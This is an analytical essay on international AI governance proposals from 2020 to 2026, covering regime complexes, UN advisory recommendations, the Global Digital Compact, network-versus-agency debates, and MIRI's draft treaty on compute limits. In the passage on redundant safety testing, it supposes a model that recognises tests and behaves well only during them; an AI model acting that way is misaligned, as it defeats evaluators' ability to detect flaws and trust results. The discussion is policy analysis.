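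Klein and Patrick compared two ways to share a technology's benefits. Vaccine funds such as Gavi attach few conditions related to misuse. The NPT promises access to civilian nuclear technology, but only to states that accept safeguards. Its conditions held partly because both superpowers wanted to limit the spread of the bomb and because countries had no other supplier. With AI, a country that dislikes American conditions may be able to buy from China.

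They also raised the question of who benefits from data. Companies in rich countries need more varied data to make their models work elsewhere. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 requires companies that use a country's genetic resources to get its consent and share the benefits with it. A similar rule for data is possible, but governments agree much less about whether a country owns its people's data than about whether it owns its genetic resources.

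Klein and Patrick expected security to be the most difficult area. They saw that if more countries joined the American restrictions on chip sales, the group would have to deny China chips while somehow encouraging it to behave responsibly. They thought confidence-building measures were more realistic. In the Cold War, these included the hotline between Washington and Moscow and invitations to observe military exercises.

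Early warning might be easier still. They suggested learning from the countries that work together to look for dangerous asteroids, and that had found about 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre wide. This example is encouraging because it shows that countries can cooperate against unlikely disasters, but AI differs from asteroids in that people can profit from it and may have reasons to hide it.

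Klein and Patrick expected a scientific panel to develop first, common standards later and strong security measures last. If they were right, a regime complex would be easier to start than an inspectorate, but it would postpone security, which was the main purpose of the agency OpenAI's founders had proposed.

### Strengthening the weak complex

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) agreed that AI already had a regime complex, but found it weak because its institutions mostly worked alone. Agreements often had little effect. All of UNESCO's members had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, but over three-quarters had not taken up UNESCO's help in carrying it out. Every G20 country endorsed fairness in AI, which led to prohibitions on facial recognition in Europe, but the Chinese authorities allowed systems that identify people's ethnicity.

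They blamed two kinds of obstacle. The first is rivalry between governments, which expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength and so are suspicious of limits. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China's representative complained that American chip restrictions were damaging the chances of cooperation. The second is that international organisations often rely on procedures from a time when they had fewer members and simpler problems. A deal among China, the EU and the United States could in theory cover most of the risk, but the three regulate AI in very different ways, and governments disagree about whether present harms or future catastrophes should come first.

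Roberts and colleagues' reasons for rejecting an IAEA for AI go beyond timing. They argued that an agency with authority over so many uses of AI would need more power over private companies than states have ever given an international body. They also shared Cihon and colleagues' fears of a rigid mandate and corporate capture. These objections are weaker against a body limited to a few frontier developers, although those developers would have the most to spend on lobbying.

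They thought creating several smaller institutions was more practical, but feared that newcomers would further divide authority. They preferred to have existing bodies share information, agree on who does what, and settle their conflicts. They suggested the OECD as a temporary centre for expert advice. It could compare countries' policies and publish the results to put peer pressure on governments. To make up for the OECD's narrow membership, the G20 could commission the work, as it has done on international tax.

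*Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change* (2014), by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott, describes how an institution can improve others without having authority over them. In this method, which Abbott called orchestration, an organisation uses incentives and other kinds of influence to recruit partners and steer them towards a common goal. The organisation can work with cities and companies when national governments refuse to act.

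Roberts and colleagues also took their precedent from climate policy, where governments relied less on one global bargain and more on action at many levels after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that AI involves sharper rivalry and deeper disagreements about values. The precedent is also weak because small, separate efforts add up much better for greenhouse gases than for the most dangerous uses of AI. A city that cuts its emissions helps a little whatever other cities do, but a country that restrains its own AI developers may achieve almost nothing if a company elsewhere releases the same dangerous model. Even for greenhouse gases, separate efforts have not been enough, since global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2010.

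The standards organisations show how much work strengthening the complex would take. Some of their technical rules for AI involve moral choices, such as what counts as fair. Companies have the money and specialists to help write these rules, but campaign groups usually do not. Roberts and colleagues doubted that simply inviting more groups would help, and wanted governments to consider whether these organisations should make such choices at all.

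### One scientific process or two

Almost everyone agreed that a scientific panel should come first, but even scientific assessment might be too much for one institution. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss how countries could reach scientific agreement on AI's risks. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) concluded from the discussion that no single institution or process could produce that agreement.

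Their argument is that a good assessment has to meet requirements that conflict:

- **Breadth and focus.** Many countries care more about missing the benefits of AI than about extreme risks. A report on risks alone may not interest them, while a report on everything would be slow and shallow.
- **Political support and speed.** Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write. For the IPCC, officials from 195 countries approve each summary line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years.
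- **Rigour and current information.** Peer review screens out weak research, but it also delays good research, and much of the newest evidence belongs to companies that do not publish it.

The international report on AI safety had already faced some of these problems. Twenty-eight countries and the EU backed it at Britain's summit in November 2023, and Bengio's team published an interim version the following May. The team worked quickly partly because Britain set the procedures and gave Bengio the final say over the text. The report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, and Ireland's representative objected that its tone was "excessively negative".

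Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. Governments would help write a broad UN report every few years. Independent scientists in a different organisation would write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. The UN could formally request the yearly report as evidence, but neither group would have to wait for the other or change its findings to match.

They found no ideal host for the yearly report. The AI safety institutes knew the models best, but their network represented few countries. The OECD had long experience of producing such reports, but China was unlikely to take part as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together national academies and scientific associations, was more independent and inclusive, but it depended on money raised for each project.

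This is expert judgement based on how existing panels work, and nobody had tested the two-report plan. The conflicts are real but do not strictly require two organisations. UNSCEAR, a UN committee on radiation, lets governments comment on its scientists' reports without approving them. Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement suited radiation better than AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions. They argued that a single process would do the job badly, but conceded that if the world could have only one, a UN report would probably be the most practical.

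### What the UN's advisers recommended

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. According to the United Nations, the body's thirty-nine members came from thirty-three countries and served as individuals. They held more than forty consultations with governments, UN agencies and other groups, and described the report as a majority consensus.

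The advisers looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the G7's statement and the declaration from Britain's summit. They found that most countries, 118 in all, belonged to none of them. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. The advisers also found a lack of coordination among the main standards organisations, which had published 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024 without agreeing on what words such as "fairness" and "safety" meant.

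The advisers made seven recommendations:

1. **A scientific panel** of independent experts, which would report every year and issue extra reports when new risks appeared.
2. **A policy dialogue** twice a year, where governments would compare rules and could share information about serious incidents.
3. **A standards exchange**, which would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps.
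4. **A network of training centres** to teach officials and researchers and give them access to computing power and data.
5. **A global fund** to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and models. The advisers noted that none of the hundred leading computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.
6. **A framework for training data**, with common principles on where the data come from and how people may use them.
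7. **An AI office** in the UN Secretariat to support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these would have power over a company or a government. The office would be the "glue" between the new initiatives and existing bodies such as the OECD and the G7. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used the term "regime complex" for the network that the office would help hold together. One of the first subjects for the dialogue would be the thresholds at which AI risks become unacceptable. Any later regulator would also need those thresholds.

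The proposed panel resembled a design that Pouget and colleagues had warned against a month earlier. They feared that a UN panel run only by scientists would have to cover too many subjects to examine advanced AI closely, and would still lack the political support that comes from involving governments. The advisers wanted independent experts to report yearly on the whole field, and expected the panel to work with outside researchers, who could supply some of the missing depth.

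### Why the advisers did not propose an agency

Guterres had asked the advisers to consider a new international agency, including what it might do and when governments might create it. They replied that the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far". Governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the advisers preferred proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year.

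The advisers also doubted the usual comparisons with nuclear weapons, aviation and shipping. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, but the advisers expected AI weapons to be neither. Aviation and shipping regulators can separate civilian from military uses much more easily than an AI regulator could. The advisers thought FATF was a better model because it can damage the reputation of a country that ignores its rules, even though it has no treaty.

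This was a judgement about 2024, and they said that it could change. They wrote that a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew "more serious, and more concentrated". Possible thresholds for starting formal talks included:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- the use of systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state;
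- signs of "superintelligence", which the advisers did not see in the systems of 2024.

An eventual agency could write safety standards, monitor AI that threatens international peace, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. States might also pool money for research and share the benefits, which would give poorer countries a reason to accept the rules.

The list improved on the monitoring that Cihon and colleagues had proposed, which had no thresholds. But the loss of traceability is the only event on it that investigators could fairly easily confirm. Some experts would have said in 2024 that the "prospect" of uncontrollable AI already existed, and others that it never would. The advisers suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left governments to decide whether to begin negotiations.

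The advisers recognised that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, so they recommended regular assessments and dialogue to watch for one. These would help governments notice a danger sooner, but not negotiate a response any faster. The advisers could have reduced the delay by asking someone to draft a treaty or test inspection methods in advance, but they recommended neither.

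The advisers' reasons match the three conditions fairly well. Experts had not agreed on the risks, so knowledge was incomplete. Governments did not want to pay for an agency, let alone obey one. The advisers said little about verification except that AI weapons would be easy to hide. They were right that an inspectorate could not have worked in 2024, but this was a weaker argument against founding an institution that started with modest tasks and added powers later, as the IAEA had done.

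### What the Global Digital Compact kept

On 22 September, three days after the advisers published their report, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology, attached to a wider UN declaration called the Pact for the Future. Diplomats had been negotiating it for months by then, so the advisers influenced it mainly through their interim report of December 2023.

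| The advisers' recommendation | What leaders agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Kept, with a requirement for balanced geographical representation |
| Policy dialogue | Kept, as a Global Dialogue on AI Governance held alongside existing UN meetings |
| Standards exchange | Reduced to a call for standards organisations to cooperate |
| Training network | Replaced by general promises of partnerships and help with training and computing |
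| Global fund | Reduced to a request that the Secretary-General suggest ways to raise voluntary money |
| Data framework | Replaced by a UN working group on data governance |
| AI office | Broadened into a request for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work |

Harris and Deb (2024) reported in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* that an early draft had called for a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. In the final text, governments no longer committed to creating such a fund.

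Leaders thus kept the two proposals that required the least from governments and did not limit their freedom to act. They still had to negotiate the details, and the General Assembly did not create the panel and the dialogue until August 2025. The United States and China had both joined the consensus, which showed that they could accept a common forum and a common source of evidence. It revealed little about whether they would accept inspection, which the Compact did not require. Leaders also did not adopt the advisers' thresholds for a stronger agency, so no government had promised to reconsider creating one if a threshold was crossed.

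### An interim institution paid for by donors

Harris and Deb thought all this was far too slow. UN officials had told them that a small team would grow into a full AI office by the end of 2025, a timetable the pair called "woefully inadequate". They proposed that philanthropists immediately fund an Interim International AI Institution, without waiting for governments to agree. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, published their plan in September 2024.

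The institution would bring fifty to sixty experts together in one place for three years. They would help any government writing AI rules, so that different countries' laws would be compatible from the start. They would also design and test a worldwide system for licensing and registering AI models, which governments could later make compulsory. In addition, they would develop methods for detecting harmful uses and common standards for marking AI-generated content. The staff would record what worked and what failed, and the UN could take over the institution after three years or sooner.

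Harris and Deb gave two reasons for acting quickly. Companies could avoid national rules by moving, and harmful tools spread across borders before governments could react. Researchers had found at least thirty-four services that used AI to create fake nude images of real people. The evidence that companies will move is weaker. They cited Altman's 2023 threat to withdraw OpenAI's products from Europe, but he soon took it back.

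Harris and Deb had a precedent for private money at the UN. In 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues, the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion of his own money to UN causes. Harris and Deb needed only tens of millions. A $30 million budget would provide about $180,000 a year for each expert, including travel and meetings. That is enough to staff a policy institute, but not to hire many of the engineers AI companies want.

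The plan did not depend on a breakthrough between the United States and China, and it would have produced some of the knowledge that a regulator needs. A tested licensing system would be valuable if governments suddenly wanted one after an accident. Harris and Deb also anticipated the main objection, that nobody had elected the donors. They called the institution "interim" because they thought it would eventually need a democratic mandate, and they wanted to limit the donors' influence. Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation active in technology policy.

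Roberts and colleagues' worry about new institutions applies here, since the interim body would have joined a crowded field. It might also have become dependent on its donors, or collapsed when the grant ended. GPAI had struggled without reliable money even though governments had founded it. Governments that refused to give power to a UN agency would hardly have given it to a private body. The plan was a sensible way to prepare for regulation, but it could not replace the states' consent.

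### Which countries can take part

Another objection to a regime complex is that it favours states rich enough to attend every forum. Cihon and colleagues raised the problem of cost in 2020, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that it affects campaign groups with little money.

Participation in the seven initiatives was uneven. The advisers found that forty-eight of Africa's fifty-four countries belonged to none of them. Cost was only part of the reason, because the G7 and G20 are closed groups that a country could not join even if it could afford to attend.

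Defenders of the regime complex had several replies. The advisers wanted the UN dialogue to meet alongside events in New York and Geneva, where most countries already have diplomats, and expected the AI office to make it easier for initiatives to work together. Klein and Patrick recommended wide membership for some tasks and small groups for others. Roberts and colleagues argued that several forums give cities, companies and campaigners more ways to be heard than one intergovernmental agency would. A single agency would not guarantee equality either, since only thirty-five of the IAEA's members sit on its Board at any time.

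These replies address who can take part better than they address who has influence. Under the 2024 arrangement, every country could speak in the UN dialogue, but a few rich countries would still write the G7's code for the companies that build the most capable models. Klein and Patrick made a related point that development aid may give a country access to AI without giving it any say in how others govern it.

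## The 2025 argument that consolidation is premature

In February 2025, as leaders gathered in Paris for an AI summit, Kerry and colleagues argued that it was an advantage to have AI governance spread across many institutions, calling the existing decentralised efforts "beneficial and the best fit" for a complex, fast-changing technology. Most of the regime-complex writers of 2024 had treated this fragmentation as a fact that governments had to manage. The paper by Kerry and colleagues is the fullest statement of the view that consolidating AI governance would be premature.

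### From uncertainty to a network

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. **Nobody fully understands the technology, and it keeps changing.** Developers were surprised by how well language models wrote computer code. A model can also gain abilities after its release, when other people train it further on their own data.
2. **AI raises many different problems.** Electricity was useful for almost everything but posed no immediate threat to national security. Nuclear energy posed such a threat but had few uses. AI combines wide use with serious danger, so it involves trade officials, safety researchers and generals all at once.
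3. **Governments want different things from it.** The United States and China want to lead, India and Brazil have ambitions of their own, and most poorer countries want access.
4. **Rivalry between the United States and China limits what everyone can agree on.** Each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, but their direct cooperation stayed narrow. Governments that already trust one another can go further, while wider groups have less common ground.
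5. **Many linked forums will therefore adapt better than one body.** Governments can pick the partners and timetable that suit each problem, and work outwards from a small core.

The argument's premises were hard to dispute in early 2025, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Uncertainty is a reason to want rules that can change quickly, and one body with the power to revise its own rules might change them faster than a dozen bodies that each have to consult their members. The rivalry between the United States and China is also a problem for networks, because the forums that cooperate most deeply tend to leave China out. China joined the declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023, but not the one at the next summit, in Seoul.

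### What the comparison with the internet adds

Kerry and colleagues modelled their proposal on the internet, which is a network of networks with no central governing body. They claim three main benefits for AI governance.

Redundancy means that several bodies can do the same job. Just as data on the internet takes another route when one is blocked, governments can continue their work in another forum when one stalls. This makes the system resilient, because no single failure or delay stops all of it. The paper's main example is the G7's work on generative AI. The G7 wrote a code of conduct, the OECD developed a way for companies to report on how they follow it, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group that supports it.

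They also expect duplication to produce "natural experiments". Different forums will try different approaches, and governments can learn from those that do better than expected and those that fail. But to learn whether a voluntary code works better than a law, for example, someone has to record how each one changed what developers did. The paper doesn't say how governments would recognise a failed forum, or who would close it. GPAI's members took four years to fold it into the OECD's work. That delay was tolerable because GPAI's troubles did little harm, but governments can't learn by trial and error from a failure that kills a very large number of people.

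The paper also cites Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of points it connects. Ten forums can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so information has many more ways to spread. But the rules of any two forums could also contradict each other, and a small foreign ministry would have more relationships to follow.

Kerry and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that many governance processes working in parallel might find solutions the way the simple units of a neural network do. But a modern neural network improves because training measures its error and adjusts the connections between units to reduce it, and no comparable process adjusts the connections between the G7, the OECD and the UN.

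### When extra bodies help

Whether duplication improves safety depends on how the institutions are arranged. Suppose three institutes each examine a new model, each catches 70 per cent of dangerous flaws, and any of them can stop the release. A flaw then gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent.

Now suppose that six countries have companies able to build a catastrophically dangerous model, and each government has a 95 per cent chance of containing its own developers. The world avoids the danger only if all six succeed. The figures are invented, but they show how the two situations differ.

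| Arrangement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three successive checks, any of which can stop a release | 1 − 0.3^3 | 97.3% of dangerous flaws caught |
| Six countries that must each contain their own developers | 0.95^6 | All six succeed 73.5% of the time |
| Three rival checks, where a developer needs approval from only one | 0.7^3 | 34.3% of dangerous flaws stopped |

Adding a fourth successive check would raise the share of flaws caught to 99.2 per cent, while adding a seventh country would lower the chance that all succeed to 69.8 per cent. Containment also depends heavily on the weakest member. If one of the six countries is only 60 per cent reliable, the chance that all succeed falls to about 46 per cent, and it could not exceed 60 per cent even if the other five were perfectly reliable.

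In the last row of the table, the three institutes are as good at catching flaws as before, but forum shopping lets the developer look for the one that misses the flaw. Successive checks provide redundancy only if everyone accepts that a single failed test stops the release, and nobody in a loose network can impose that rule.

The share of flaws the institutes catch together also depends on how independent their tests are. If one flaw in ten is undetectable by any of their tests, each institute might still catch 70 per cent of flaws overall, but together they would catch about 89 per cent instead of 97.3. This is a realistic worry because safety institutes share methods, and a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass all three institutes' tests despite its flaws.

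Redundancy is therefore a good reason to have several groups test models, collect incident reports and assess the science, but it does little to stop the most reckless developer in the least careful country. A central body would not automatically stop that developer either, since it would have to make the weakest government more reliable. Redundancy also does not require several institutions, because one agency could employ three separate teams of testers.

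### How fast the network moved in 2023

Kerry and colleagues' main evidence that networks are fast is the response to ChatGPT. They write that a "six-month span" produced the G7's Hiroshima Process and the codes of conduct that followed from it, the White House's voluntary commitments from AI companies, and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's summit.

The dates suggest that the burst took longer than about six months, unless the count starts at the Hiroshima summit. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, the White House announced its commitments in July, and governments issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Eleven months is still quick for diplomacy, since the IAEA opened three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it.

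But the IAEA had a treaty, while everything on the 2023 list was voluntary, so the list is better evidence that voluntary commitments are quick than that decentralised governance is. Governments can agree on voluntary texts quickly even in large organisations, and the UN General Assembly adopted its two 2024 resolutions on AI without a vote. Binding rules have taken much longer, even within the network. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and in 2026 the EU delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by another sixteen months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

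These four efforts were also connected. According to Kerry and colleagues, the White House commitments became the basis for the G7's principles and code, and the idea of a code had come up earlier in talks between the United States and the EU. Ideas spread easily between friendly governments, which is a strength of the network, but mistakes spread with them, so several documents based on the same draft are not independent checks.

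### Whether internet governance shows that self-organisation lasts

Kerry and colleagues cite the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) as evidence that networks last. This non-profit coordinates the internet's names and numerical addresses, so that the same web address leads to the same place everywhere. Companies, engineers, governments and user groups all help run it. Kerry and colleagues say ICANN's experience demonstrates that "self-organizing stakeholder governance can work in an enduring way". Kerry knows ICANN well, since he worked on its reform first as a US official and then at the law firm that advised on it.

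ICANN was founded in 1998, and the internet still has one naming system. A Georgia Tech article about a history of ICANN by Milton Mueller, a professor there, credits ICANN's form of governance with largely shielding the internet from geopolitical pressure.

For most of that time, however, ICANN had a powerful government behind it. CircleID's *Internet Governance* explains that the US Department of Commerce oversaw a contract for ICANN's central function. The United States announced in March 2014 that it would give up this role, and did so in 2016. Internet Governance Project's *New Book* (2025) describes fifteen years of organisational and accountability problems before that, along with conflicts over sovereignty because Washington would not give up control. When Kerry and colleagues wrote, ICANN had operated without US backing for less than nine years.

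ICANN is also an odd example of decentralisation. Mueller (2015) counts the functions it runs among the internet's few centralised points of control. The internet works through thousands of independent networks and one narrow central body that keeps their addresses consistent. For AI, this precedent would support having many institutions, including a small global one with a limited technical job, such as keeping a common register of incidents.

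A crisis in Africa tested this system a few months after the paper came out. Five regional registries hand out internet addresses, and the African one, AFRINIC, was under a court-appointed receiver. Its June 2025 board election was annulled after allegations of fraud and misused proxy votes, according to CircleID's *ICANN Warns of Governance Crisis at AFRINIC Amid Allegations and Legal Challenges*. ICANN had intervened before the vote, and in July it wrote to the receiver and the government of Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based. The Number Resource Organization (2025), which speaks for the regional registries, supported ICANN's efforts. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) called the intervention an over-reach and preferred to rely on the courts. The trouble stayed within one region, as defenders of networks would predict,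 but somebody still had to intervene, and the participants disagreed about who had the right to do so.

The deeper difference between ICANN and AI governance is the incentive to stay. Self-organisation lasts more easily when leaving harms the leaver most. A country that leaves the common naming system mainly hurts itself, because other people's computers can no longer find its websites, whereas a developer may gain a lead over its competitors by leaving a safety agreement that they stay in.

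Kerry and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that AI raises much broader public policy questions than domain names do, so governments need a larger role. They also treat the internet as a warning, because its networks spread harmful information and engineers had to add security and privacy later.

### Premature, or never

Kerry and colleagues also concede that differences between national rules can weaken oversight, let companies choose the most convenient country and start a race to the bottom. They acknowledge that the G7 is small and wealthy, and that poorer countries need better access to the organisations that write technical standards. On military AI, they say no broad consensus is possible until the United States and China agree, so the number of forums hardly matters for that subject.

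Some passages support "premature" in its ordinary sense. Kerry and colleagues say that certain issues "need time to ripen" and governments will need longer to build coalitions for "more coherent international governance". A reader could conclude that a central body might be suitable in ten years.

Other passages rule that out. The paper says that networks "will remain the singular form" of international cooperation able to keep up with AI, and that no single body will have the capacity to do the job without multiple coalitions and outside experts. Waiting does not answer an objection based on AI's speed, and the paper gives no reason to expect a slowdown. It names no event or test result that would change its conclusion, and it barely discusses inspection. Its argument is therefore closer to saying that consolidation can never work while AI develops at this pace than to saying that it is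 too early. That is a respectable position, but evidence that conditions have improved would do little to answer it.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes three of the original four, repeats the recommendation to expand the network instead of consolidating it. The paper also summarises a discussion held that April by the forum that Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Participants agreed that fragmentation can cause problems unless someone deliberately maps and coordinates the many instruments. Some said that reconciling overlapping duties is hardest for small organisations and public bodies. The paper also describes a meeting in July where one speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor.

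A conductor has more authority than anyone in the 2025 network, so this is a partial move towards centralisation, though not towards a regulator. The forum includes officials from a limited range of governments. Brookings lists Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

The 2025 paper also discloses its publishers' donors. Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donor members of CEPS. These companies would have to obey a global regulator, so readers have good reason to check the evidence carefully. But the donations do not show that the argument is wrong, and the paper states that they did not influence its findings. AI companies also do not all want the same thing, since OpenAI's founders had asked for an inspectorate.

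### The case that waiting is the greater danger

A November 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the technology itself would come too early. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their full draft agreement, with fifteen articles and commentary, would halt progress towards such systems until developers could build them safely, which might take decades.

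The main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations go into training a model:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
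| More than 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 as the threshold at which a developer would need a licence. This draft would ban development from that same threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could build a successor on the same scale.

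The draft would give governments 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared and monitored facility. It also restricts research, because better methods would weaken a limit on computing alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could produce as capable a model as a run at today's upper limit. But governments would find it much harder to define and defend limits on which ideas scientists may pursue than a limit on chips.

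An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement but would have to negotiate for a seat on the Council.

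This arrangement is partly decentralised, because the technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would also run its own verification. Scher and colleagues value this partly for its redundancy, so supporters of networks are not alone in valuing redundancy. The team had earlier favoured a more centralised authority. The new arrangement suits two rivals that would never rely on someone else's inspectors, but a surprise inspection would need the Council's consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of itself.

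Members could respond to a country that seemed to be building superintelligence with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, even if that country had never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Few governments have ever accepted terms like these, and the two most important ones are the least used to doing so.

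**Stages.** Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, so they sketch one possible path with six stages:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips and to research verification.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
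3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on safety, while governments deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence carefully.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting partly because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Chips also spread more widely every year. Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state data centres probably did not exist in 2025 but might later. On this view, verification is getting harder, and a government that waits for better conditions will miss its chance.

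That last argument is strong and, unlike other parts of the case, doesn't depend on believing that extinction is likely. Scher and colleagues say that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything, so most respondents gave a lower figure. A government that thought the risk was one in a thousand might reasonably refuse to give up decades of progress in medicine and industry.

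### How each side might answer the other

Kerry and colleagues would probably reply that nobody is offering this agreement. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took American support for a declaration at that year's Delhi summit as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. Diplomats who spent their time on a treaty neither power wanted would have less time for testing and incident reports. Kerry and colleagues might add that fixed limits suit a technology that improves predictably, whereas they had just seen the Chinese company DeepSeek produce a competitive model despite American chip controls. They also note that many countries with little AI see going without it as the existential risk, and those countries would have little say in an agreement run by two powers.

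Scher and colleagues would probably answer that it does not matter how fast a voluntary declaration can be made if it cannot stop anyone. Their estimates fit the example of the six countries. They think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did. MIRI answers the objection that outsiders would race ahead by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect them. That is plausible while the supply of chips remains concentrated, which Scher and colleagues would give as another reason for acting early.

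The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed a middle position in July 2026, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly, and outsiders could check almost everything except the model weights. This would keep development spread out but put its pace under a common agreement. It would require less sacrifice than a halt, but inspectors would have the harder task of distinguishing permitted from forbidden progress, year after year.

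The two sides disagree more about the eventual goal than about the next few years. The first two of MIRI's stages need no global institution, and a supporter of networks could accept most of the measures in them, including a hotline, research on verification, and advance notice of large training runs. The conflict begins at the third stage, when the United States and China would have to limit their own companies.

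## What the separate bodies had delivered by mid-2026

Kerry and colleagues, who called consolidation premature in 2025, expected many linked forums to do the work that others wanted from one global institution. By the summer of 2026, most of these forums had produced something outsiders could judge. They had done a good deal to describe the risks of advanced AI but much less to limit what developers could build.

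### Two scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's 2023 summit and covers only general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say over the text. The United States backed the first full edition in 2025 but not the second.

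The UN's scientific panel covers a wider subject. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its forty members, from thirty-seven countries, the following February. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report took about four months, compared with several years for an IPCC assessment. In that time, the panel met once in person, for three days, and more than sixty times online.

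The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Governments must therefore either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act on their own, will follow their instructions. It also listed questions it could not answer, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic by lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons.

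By mid-2026 governments had a shared account of the dangers, but no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. The panel was unlikely to supply one. Its mandate excludes military AI and bars it from prescribing policy, and its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues.

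The arrangement closely resembles what Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024, with a broad UN report and a narrower yearly report on advanced AI from a separate group. However, they wanted the UN report only every few years, and the panel must produce one annually. The two groups are also less separate than Pouget and colleagues intended. Bengio leads both, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for its central point about the dilemma. This keeps the reports consistent, but it also means the Safety Report can't give governments a fully independent second opinion on the UN report.

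### The dispute over the panel's independence

The United States let the General Assembly create the panel by consensus, but six months later it voted against appointing the members. The vote was 117 to 2, according to the United Nations. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did America's allies. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported.

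The panel has no authority over any company or state, yet the country with most of the world's AI computing power still turned against it. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to start with a harmless scientific body and add powers later, as governments did with the IAEA.

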